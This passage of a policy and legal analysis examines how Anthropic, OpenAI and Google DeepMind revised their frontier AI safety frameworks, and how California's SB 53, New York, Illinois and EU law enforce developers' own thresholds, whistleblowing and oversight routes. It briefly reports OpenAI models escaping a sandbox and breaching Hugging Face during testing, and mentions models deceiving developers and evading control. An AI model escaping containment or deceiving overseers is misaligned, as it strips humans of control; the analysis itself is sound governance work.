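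The merger removed the lower threshold two weeks after Anthropic explained, on February 10, its doubtful finding that Opus 4.6 was below it. Anthropic had made that decision under the old text, so the change did not affect it. But the company no longer had to make the same judgment about its next model, which would almost certainly have been harder.

GovAI points out that Anthropic did not explain why it removed nuclear and radiological weapons or references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had only been an area under assessment, never a formal threshold. Anthropic may now think that these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though later in the year OpenAI slowed down a model because of its cyber capabilities. Outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's reasoning because the company has not given it.

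An auditor also has to follow the documents that duties have been moved to. The Roadmap has its own archive of past goals. In February, Anthropic set a goal of matching or exceeding all the participants in its bug bounties at finding jailbreaks by January 1, 2027, and expressed "moderate confidence" that it could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. This is a good record for one goal, and the old wording and target date remain public. However, Anthropic assesses its own progress and promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it cannot meet it.

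### The case for rewriting the policy

Anthropic had expected that reaching a threshold would produce agreement about the danger and prompt other companies and governments to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explains that its models instead entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

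The company also argued that it might be impossible to build the higher levels of safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to act. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. This counts in its favor, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition harder to detect than an open retreat.

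Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, goes further and thinks the new policy is better even setting competition aside. He sees the policy mainly as a "forcing function", a public goal that makes a busy company do something it would otherwise neglect. His best example is protection against jailbreaks, which required many departments to cooperate. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy, and that the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable.

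ASL-4 had the opposite effect, by Karnofsky's account. Defending a model against state-backed hackers within the expected time seemed impossible without a long pause. Staff could either gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the requirement never applied. Karnofsky describes the incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold as "an enormous amount of pressure". He does not think this pressure led to any unreasonable determinations, but he wanted to remove it.

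He therefore asks people to judge each revision on its merits. He says it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. He denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, because this revision took about a year of effort. He also says the company did not wait until it had to use its competitor clause because a last-minute change would have taught other developers that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

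Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy like this. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra six months later partly contradicts his prediction. It was short and had more than one cause, but it suggests that such thresholds can sometimes affect what a company does, even to its disadvantage.

### The promise people thought they had

The critics' main complaint was about what Anthropic had led people to believe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects much of the evidence. When a critic complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him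 more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

Hubinger replies that he was describing where the thresholds were, not promising that they would never change. A commitment can indeed state its conditions clearly and still be open to amendment. But his reply does not address why people cared about the conditions. Habryka argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment when the condition is met.

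People may have acted on the impression that Anthropic's commitments were firm. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, suggests that Anthropic and its staff used this impression to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts some of this. He writes that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He maintains that Anthropic has followed whichever version was in force.

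English courts sometimes hold a public body to a promise on which people have relied, but generally only if the promise was clear and had no relevant qualification. By that standard, the critics' case is mixed. The policy always allowed for amendments and, from 2024, contained the broad competitor clause, so a careful reader could not have relied on an unconditional pause. But employees gave people a stronger impression in conversation, and the company put the commitment at the front and left the qualification in a footnote.

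Most of the critics did not ask Anthropic to keep a policy that made no sense. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but should still answer for breaking a promise. thezvi agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to break the old rules in practice. He also concludes that readers should treat what the company now calls commitments as statements of intent. This may be too strong for duties that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a Risk Report every six months, but it is a sensible way to read promises about future restraint.

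Outsiders also had far less warning than insiders. Thomas recalls that staff could follow early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025, more than a year before it took effect. Karnofsky began to push for it the following month. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy. The company had not yet decided to drop that commitment, and internal debate alone did not require it to change the policy. But in the last three months before version 3.0 took effect, when drafts close to the final text were circulating widely among staff, Anthropic could have told the public that the commitment was under review.

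### GovAI's verdict and the first results

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, started out critical and became more favorable. They thought Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the competitor clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed.

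GovAI's reservations are about what Anthropic could have kept or added. A pause would have credibly signaled serious danger, and GovAI doubts that reporting high risk would get the same reaction. It suggests that the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required Board approval to release models above a certain capability. These measures would have demanded little of Anthropic and would be reasonable whatever its competitors did. GovAI also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

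The Risk Reports have so far been more useful than some critics expected. After the August report, thezvi wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical, because Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. The correction of the February risk rating supports his revised view. Whether the reports make up for the lost commitment depends on what readers can do with the information. If nobody can act on it, embarrassment is the only pressure the reports put on the company.

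thezvi also promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Anthropic's delay in November is a partial test. It was longer than most critics would have predicted, but it is probably too early to tell how much it cost.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced the December 2023 beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. The beta graded models from Low to Critical in four areas, including persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Version 2 dropped the two lower grades and judged capability separately from safeguards. This clarified what each threshold measured, but a company can find safeguards "sufficient" more easily than it can lower a score on a fixed scale.

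In version 2, OpenAI also removed persuasion, which it now addresses through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior, neither of which contains capability thresholds. Long-range autonomy, the condition at issue in the February dispute, became a research topic with no threshold. The new version took effect a day before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and the company applied it to both. OpenAI therefore changed the standard while it was assessing the models, though nobody has shown that they would have failed under the beta. The text has since stayed the same for more than a year and a half, and a rewrite has been pending since August 2026.

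Google DeepMind issued version 1 of its framework in May 2024, version 2 in February 2025 and version 3 in September 2025. Version 2 tightened the framework by adding recommended security levels for each threshold and an approach to deceptive models. It also replaced the original autonomy threshold and warned that the company's own adoption of the framework might depend on what others did. Version 3 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, roughly the area OpenAI had removed from its framework five months earlier, and extended some safety reviews to large-scale internal use. The two companies revised their frameworks in opposite directions on a similar danger within the same year, which suggests that better evidence alone did not drive both changes.

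### Learning or opportunism

A company may publish the same amendment whether it has learned something or wants an easier rule. Outsiders can rarely prove its motive, but they can check whether it behaved as an honest company would when revising its rules. The table applies three checks to Anthropic's most disputed changes.

| Change | Reason published | Redline | Model it affected or nearly affected |
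|---|---|---|---|
| Longer evaluation interval, October 2024 | Yes | No | None in particular |
| Insider exemption, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Opus 4, released eight days later |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Yes for the main changes, no for nuclear and cyber | No | The successors to Opus 4.6 |
| New weapons threshold, May 2026 | One phrase | Yes | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, assessed by June |
| AI research threshold, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Models in the August *Risk Report* |

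Anthropic does best on publishing reasons. Published reasons are useful because outsiders can later check whether the company follows the same reasoning when it is inconvenient. Anthropic's reasoning for the insider exemption holds up fairly well. It argued that insiders mattered little to the risk from known weapons. For automated AI research, where it expects stronger attackers, it now recommends protection against even a company's own CEO.

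Notice is the weakest point. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can change a threshold and apply it on the same day. The company has a good reason to keep this power when it tightens a threshold, since nobody should have to wait for a new safeguard, but loosening one is much less urgent. It is most informative to check whether the new text governs a model that the company has already begun to assess, because Fuller's objection to retroactive rules applies most directly in that case.

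A company can also change what it does without revising its policy. In November, Amodei described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward the laws he proposes, and said he hoped to "formalize" them over time. Anthropic had not changed the policy by December 2. These steps may well be stricter than anything in version 3.4, but until Anthropic writes them into a policy, it can drop them without publishing a new version, a redline or a log entry.

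## When the law adopts the company's own thresholds

A statute can require a company to follow its own framework. California was the first US state to pass such a law for frontier AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers still write their own thresholds, but the state can now penalize a large developer for not following its framework.

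### How SB 53 turns a threshold into a duty

California's SB 53, archived in full by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", the companies in this group that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

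A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

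The words "comply with", which lawmakers added late, make the company's text enforceable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the bill as it stood in July 2025, when it would have required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol that described its subjects "in specific detail". The committee proposed adding capability thresholds. The final act includes thresholds and the duty to comply but not the requirement of specific detail, so companies' promises are more binding but can be less precise.

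The committee also wanted developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The final act instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a model. These summaries would usually reveal that a model had exceeded a threshold, but the act does not separately require developers to disclose it.

Companies can still change their thresholds. A large developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification. A company could loosen a threshold on June 1, release a model under the new wording on June 5 and publish the change on June 30 without missing the deadline. The attorney general could argue that the published text still applied on June 5,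 but the act does not address the question. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the date they take effect is stricter.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer complies with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law. Because the exemption covers only statements, a company that honestly misapplied its threshold could not use it as a defense against a charge of failing to comply with its framework, though the penalty would depend on how severe the violation was. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for penalties.

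### What the developer still decides

California's SB 53 refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and does not say how high they should be. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that it relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims. The guide treats how detailed the frameworks should be as a question California still has to settle.

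A company's freedom to set its own thresholds under SB 53 probably has some limit. Suppose a company's only biological threshold were the ability to create and release a new pandemic virus without human help. A model could fall far below that threshold and still give a novice enough expert-level help with a known weapon to kill more than 50 people. The attorney general could argue that the company had failed to define thresholds for the risks the act covers. The company could reply that the act only requires it to describe its approach, which it had done. The wording somewhat favors the company, but the act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. In practice, SB 53 sets the size of the harm and leaves the company to decide what level of capability would lead to it, which tests would reveal that capability and how certain the results must be.

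There are good reasons for the law to leave so much open. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 itself shows how a detailed rule can miss an incident. It defines exactly which safety incidents a developer must report to the state, and the Hugging Face breach was not one of them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The duty generally covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers some cases of models deceiving their developer, but not deception during tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI's vaguer Critical threshold at least gave critics a basis for asking whether the breach had crossed it.

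### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California's model, in which developers write the thresholds. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the independent audits that Illinois requires.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
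|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | AI Act, with a voluntary code |
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 | Not an annual compliance audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
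| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois copied New York's penalties and, like California, excuses false statements made in good faith. Sources disagree about audits in New York. The newsletter article *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition* reports that developers there must audit their efforts annually. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and the other law firms treat the independent audit as what sets Illinois apart.

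*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the Illinois audit as checking whether companies comply "with their own standards". An auditor can easily check whether a company ran its tests on time and whether the right executive approved the result. But if the framework calls for a "holistic judgment", the auditor may be able to confirm only that somebody made one. To reject that judgment, the auditor would have to supply a standard that the company had left out. The audits should therefore be most useful for frameworks that are already fairly precise.

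The EU's code of practice specifies what a threshold should look like in more detail than the state laws do. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do, under the code's safety and security chapter. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. A company can use other criteria for acceptable risk if tiers are unsuitable. The company again decides the level of each tier.

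OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the code's vocabulary in using the phrase "measurable thresholds", but it puts no number in the top cyber tier. The requirement for a tier that a model has not yet reached may have more effect. The May version has no cyber tier above the one that matches the Critical threshold, which Astra has met, so OpenAI seems to need either a new tier or another criterion for models like Astra.

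The EU also has the strongest enforcement powers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw it. But the public sees less of the rule. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the "publicly available summary" of the framework it maintains under the code, so a European official may be able to check OpenAI against a fuller text than outside experts can read.

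### What a breach would cost

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that can incur it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. The penalty is far smaller relative to a leading developer's revenue. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day.

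The total could be higher, because the act does not define how to count violations. If a court treated each day of a month-long breach as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million, or about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. If complying with a threshold delayed a model by a week and reduced Anthropic's revenue for that week by 1%, the company would lose about $13 million. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the maximum fine for a single violation than accept that delay.

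An EU fine could affect the decision, since the maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover would be $300 million. The American laws seem to rely more on embarrassment, because a company that markets itself as safe would not want a court to find that it had broken its own safety rules. These laws may also work through employees, who can tell their managers that a safeguard is legally required.

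### Why exact promises carry more legal risk

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, because a demanding promise is harder to keep and an exact one makes a breach easier to prove. The table compares three promises a company might make.

| Promise | What the state would have to prove | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To test models every three months | The dates of the tests | Easy |
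| To add protections if a model significantly helps novices build weapons | That the help was significant and the protections were missing | Needs expert evidence, which the company can dispute |
| To take appropriate measures in light of all the evidence | That the measures were clearly inappropriate | Very hard |

Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. If SB 53 had been in force and the deadline had been part of the framework Anthropic maintained under the law, the company would have been admitting to a violation. A rival that had promised only to test "regularly" could have tested later without facing a penalty.

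For a rough estimate of this incentive, suppose a company has a 20% chance of falling short of what the public expects, and the state could prove it 90% of the time if the company's promise was exact but only 5% of the time if it was vague. At the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.9 × $1 million = $180,000 with the exact promise and 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10,000 with the vague one. The $170,000 saving is small for a company like Anthropic, which earned that much in under a minute and a half.

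The fines are therefore too small to explain much of the vagueness on their own, or to do much to prevent breaches. Legal departments may also worry about the cost of an investigation and the possibility that a breach would help someone who later sued over an accident. Higher fines would give companies stronger reasons to keep their promises, but also to avoid making exact ones. Unless the law also set minimum content for the frameworks, companies could respond by writing frameworks that require very little and are easy to follow.

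The deadlines in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fit this explanation. OpenAI promises to assess the framework every 12 months and publish material changes within 30 days, as California already requires. It also promises to consider updating its reports on its most capable models every six months, the interval in the EU code. OpenAI adds almost no deadlines beyond these, but it presents the document as a way to meet "baseline legal requirements", so there is little reason to expect much more.

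### Two documents, one of them enforceable

Leading developers now keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026, when it declared its *Frontier Governance Framework* to be its framework under SB 53.

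Companies have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does, so OpenAI might miss some of them if it used that framework to comply. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but the law counts some cyberattacks as catastrophic risks, so the company has to address them somewhere. OpenAI also has to identify which subsidiary is responsible in each jurisdiction. A separate document lets a company experiment with its voluntary policy without creating new legal duties, which may encourage it to promise more in that policy.

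Other evidence suggests legal caution. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates to the compliance document are necessary and oversees them. The document leaves out the *Preparedness Framework*'s halt to development at Critical and the misalignment safeguards at issue in the February dispute. Since May, the Midas Project's argument that OpenAI broke California law has been harder to apply to new models, because OpenAI now identifies a different document as the one the law requires it to follow. The timing does not prove a motive. OpenAI had been subject to the California law since January, and the Commission's power to impose fines was due to start in August.

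The table shows how the two OpenAI documents would apply to the same conduct, taking OpenAI's designation at face value.

| What OpenAI does | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* | Penalty for breaking its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a model although it considers the remaining risk unacceptable | Breach | Breach | Yes |
| Continues developing a model at the top cyber level before specifying safeguards | Breach | No express rule against it | Unlikely |
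| Uses a High cyber model widely in-house without safeguards against misalignment | Breach on the critics' reading | Covers internal use only in some cases | Doubtful |
| Makes a material change to the compliance document and does not publish it | Not covered | Breach | Yes |

California could argue that the voluntary document binds OpenAI too. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how it decides on deployment. OpenAI could respond that the act refers to "a" framework and that it has publicly identified which one it means. A company might also stop publishing a stricter voluntary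 policy if publication automatically made the policy enforceable. OpenAI probably has the better argument about the documents as a whole, but its argument is weaker for the appendix that the newer document cites.

OpenAI could break the law by misrepresenting its voluntary policy, even if that policy is not the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced that it had followed its *Preparedness Framework* when it knew it had not, the statement could be illegal even though the breach was not. The state might also use its general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Attorney General, that law allows court orders as well as penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court order to follow the policy could matter much more than the penalties.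 It is uncertain whether the law covers a voluntary safety policy, and a company that had clearly reserved the right to change its policy would have a reasonable defense.

### Lack of fair notice

A developer facing a penalty might argue that its own framework was too unclear for it to know what it had to do. No court appears to have decided whether a developer can use this defense under SB 53 or a similar law.

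American courts sometimes cancel penalties for lack of fair notice. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of an unclear rule on disposing of toxic chemicals. But it threw out General Electric's $25,000 fine because the company could not have been reasonably certain of that interpretation beforehand. A developer could make the same argument if the attorney general adopted an unexpected reading of its threshold.

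This defense is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself. General Electric had to guess what an agency meant, whereas a developer can ask its own staff and clarify its framework whenever it likes. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court accepted more vagueness in economic regulation than in other laws, partly because a business may be able to get a rule clarified.

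The defense still has some force, because a company can know what it meant without knowing how a court will read its words. The state also requires large developers to write thresholds for abilities that nobody can yet measure well. A developer's case would be strongest if it had published a reasonable interpretation early and applied it consistently, and weakest if it first explained its interpretation when it needed to rely on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

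A court could take a middle course between excusing the company and fining it heavily by adopting the stricter reading without penalizing past conduct, as in the General Electric case. Outsiders would then know what the threshold required, and the company would not be penalized for a mistake it could not have foreseen. The disadvantage is that every developer might be able to breach each unclear clause once without penalty.

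### Reading an unclear promise against its author

In contract law, by contrast, courts interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and California codifies this rule in section 1654 of its Civil Code. The rule suits a developer's framework well because outsiders cannot negotiate the wording.

A framework is not a contract, and a court may hesitate to use a contract rule to impose a penalty. The instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally helps the state only if it also covers the framework the company wrote under the act. Lawmakers could settle the matter with a sentence. Until they do, a court would probably look first at the clause's wording and purpose, and consider who wrote it only if those gave no answer.

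Such a rule would partly offset the incentive to be vague, since a company would gain nothing from a clause with two possible meanings. It would do little about clauses that openly leave the decision to the company. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside expert input and that it tailors its safeguards "as appropriate", and no rule about ambiguity can turn these phrases into firm duties. Companies that feared the rule might therefore replace unclear promises with clearly optional ones, which would give outsiders less protection on paper but show them how little the company had promised.

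### Proposals for thresholds set by the state

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) recommends that California, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. A baseline would give companies less reason to write vague thresholds, because loose wording would not let them avoid the minimum.

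These are still proposals. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported on December 2 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August for some stricter rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. Monitoring is easier to write into law than a capability threshold, because officials can check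 whether it is running without deciding how dangerous the model is.

Congress could also remove the state duties, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks the bill would do more harm than good as written because it would broadly displace state AI laws. If Congress overrode the state laws without an equivalent duty to comply, American developers would again be free to treat their thresholds as voluntary, except where European law or another legal duty applied.

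## Who can challenge a decision, and by what route

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Anyone else who thinks a developer has misjudged a threshold has to persuade the company or the state to act, or find another law to sue under. The table lists routes inside the company first, then those outside it.

| Route | Who may use it | Evidence they see | Who decides | Possible remedy |
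|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of noncompliance | Staff | What their work gives them access to | Company officers | The company corrects the breach |
| Board or Trust | Directors; at Anthropic, also the trustees | Internal reports and briefings | The Board; in some cases the Trust | The Board can overrule executives; the Trust can request an outside review |
| Commissioned review | Experts the company engages | What the company shares | The company | Published criticism |
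| Government testing | Testing institutes | The model and some test results | The company; in the EU, also the AI Office | Advice; in the EU, limits on the model or its withdrawal |
| Protected disclosure | In California, mainly staff who handle severe safety risks | What they see at work | The attorney general or a federal authority | An investigation, and protection from retaliation |
| Watchdog complaint | Anyone | Published documents | The attorney general, who need not respond | None guaranteed |
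| State enforcement | State attorneys general | Documents they can subpoena | A court | Penalties and court orders |
| Private suit | Under California's unfair competition law, those who have lost money or property | Published documents, then any the court makes the company hand over | A court | Court orders and repayment |

Staff see the most evidence but depend on the company for their jobs. Courts are independent of the company, though they usually hear a case long after the model has come into use.

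### Raising the matter inside the company

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to this procedure that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route helps when the rule is vague, because an employee who isn't sure what "significantly help" requires can ask without accusing a colleague.

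The Responsible Scaling Officer receives these reports, but also approves determinations and interprets the policy. Version 2.2 partly addressed this conflict by sending complaints about the officer's own conduct to members of the Board. But someone who thinks the company wrongly found a model below a threshold is challenging a decision the officer approved, even if nobody suspects the officer of misconduct.

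OpenAI employees can report violations of the *Preparedness Framework* under the company's general policy for raising concerns. They can also ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, so they can object to the argument for a determination, which outsiders usually see only after release. OpenAI promises to investigate, but the company decides whether the objection is right and what to do about it.

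A board has more power than staff have under either procedure. OpenAI's Board can stop a release by reversing the leadership's decision. The state also has some influence. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, notes that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta could presumably object if the committee skipped a review, but he would find it harder to challenge the committee's conclusion.

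### The Trust and the outside reviewers

Version 3.0 required external review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and left out important information. The second condition makes sense because outsiders need a reviewer less when they can read the whole argument themselves. But the first let Anthropic decide, through its own finding on the AI research threshold, whether anyone outside would check that finding.

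Version 3.2 reduced this problem in April 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, so the company no longer has sole control over whether a review happens or who carries it out. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic found that its models were below the AI research threshold, while METR thought they had plausibly crossed it. Under the original conditions, Anthropic's finding would have meant that no review was necessary, but under version 3.2 the Trust could have asked for one because the finding was in doubt.

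The trustees need to know when a finding is doubtful to use this power well, but much of their information comes from the company's own briefings. The policy gives outsiders no right to petition them. A critic with good evidence can write to a trustee, but the trustee does not have to answer or explain a refusal.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February and August reports, and in October it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This work led Anthropic to plan corrections to the February report, and readers learned from it that experts with access to confidential evidence were less sure than the company about the threshold. But Anthropic did not reverse its finding in either report, and METR could not make it do so. All three assessments concerned AI research, so they did not test Anthropic's doubtful June finding on new biological and chemical weapons.

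SecureBio got a more concrete result than METR when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, because it found a specific fault that OpenAI could fix before launch without reconsidering a threshold. METR disputed whether the evidence justified a conclusion, and a company can answer that kind of criticism by acknowledging uncertainty and keeping the conclusion.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers. Their staff have technical expertise and no stake in a launch. They may also have security clearances, which help with evidence about weapons. But a government tester who disagrees with a company's determination can usually only advise the company to change it, and a company that dislikes the advice could offer less access next time.

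The EU has a stronger version of this route. The AI Office can demand access to a model whether or not the developer agrees. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a panel of independent scientists can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel cannot overrule a developer's determination, but its alert can prompt a review of the evidence by an official who has the power to restrict the model. California has no comparable mechanism, and its attorney general chooses which concerns to pursue.

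### Who counts as a whistleblower

Under SB 53, a developer may not prevent some employees from taking a concern to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its action.

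California's AI law protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The definition fits a biosecurity tester well, but probably not a sales manager who hears that executives ignored the tester's results. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary policy is not by itself illegal.

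The split between voluntary and compliance frameworks matters to employees as well as regulators. Suppose a covered employee at OpenAI believes the company has misapplied a threshold. If the rule is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the breach may violate SB 53, and the law protects a report of it. If the rule is only in the *Preparedness Framework*, the report is protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company has violated SB 53 in some other way, such as through a misleading statement, or that its conduct poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

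The danger test excludes some useful criticism. When METR objected to the Opus 4.6 survey, for example, it thought the reasoning was poor but the risk was very low. An employee with the same objection in February could not have claimed that the model posed a substantial danger. The employee could still have used an internal channel, but SB 53 might not have protected a report to the state.

The protection also doesn't cover employees who go to a journalist. That limit is reasonable where the evidence could help someone build a weapon, but it means the public may learn nothing if officials decide not to act. From 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual report on protected disclosures. The report may show how many employees came forward, but probably not which threshold they were worried about.

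### Complaints from people outside

Watchdogs have to rely mainly on what companies publish, as the Midas Project did in its February complaint against OpenAI. A watchdog that complains has no right to see further evidence or the company's reply, and it cannot appeal if officials do nothing.

SB 53 creates one official channel for the public, through which anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must also report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but KQED points out that they report to the state and not to the public. The channel is much more useful to someone who knows of a serious incident than to someone who thinks a company should have treated a model as having crossed a threshold, because in the second case there may not yet be an incident to report.

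The Hugging Face breach came to light mainly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. If a model had escaped but stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have had anything to complain about. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems. Both measures would help the state decide which complaints to investigate.

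### From investigation to lawsuit in California

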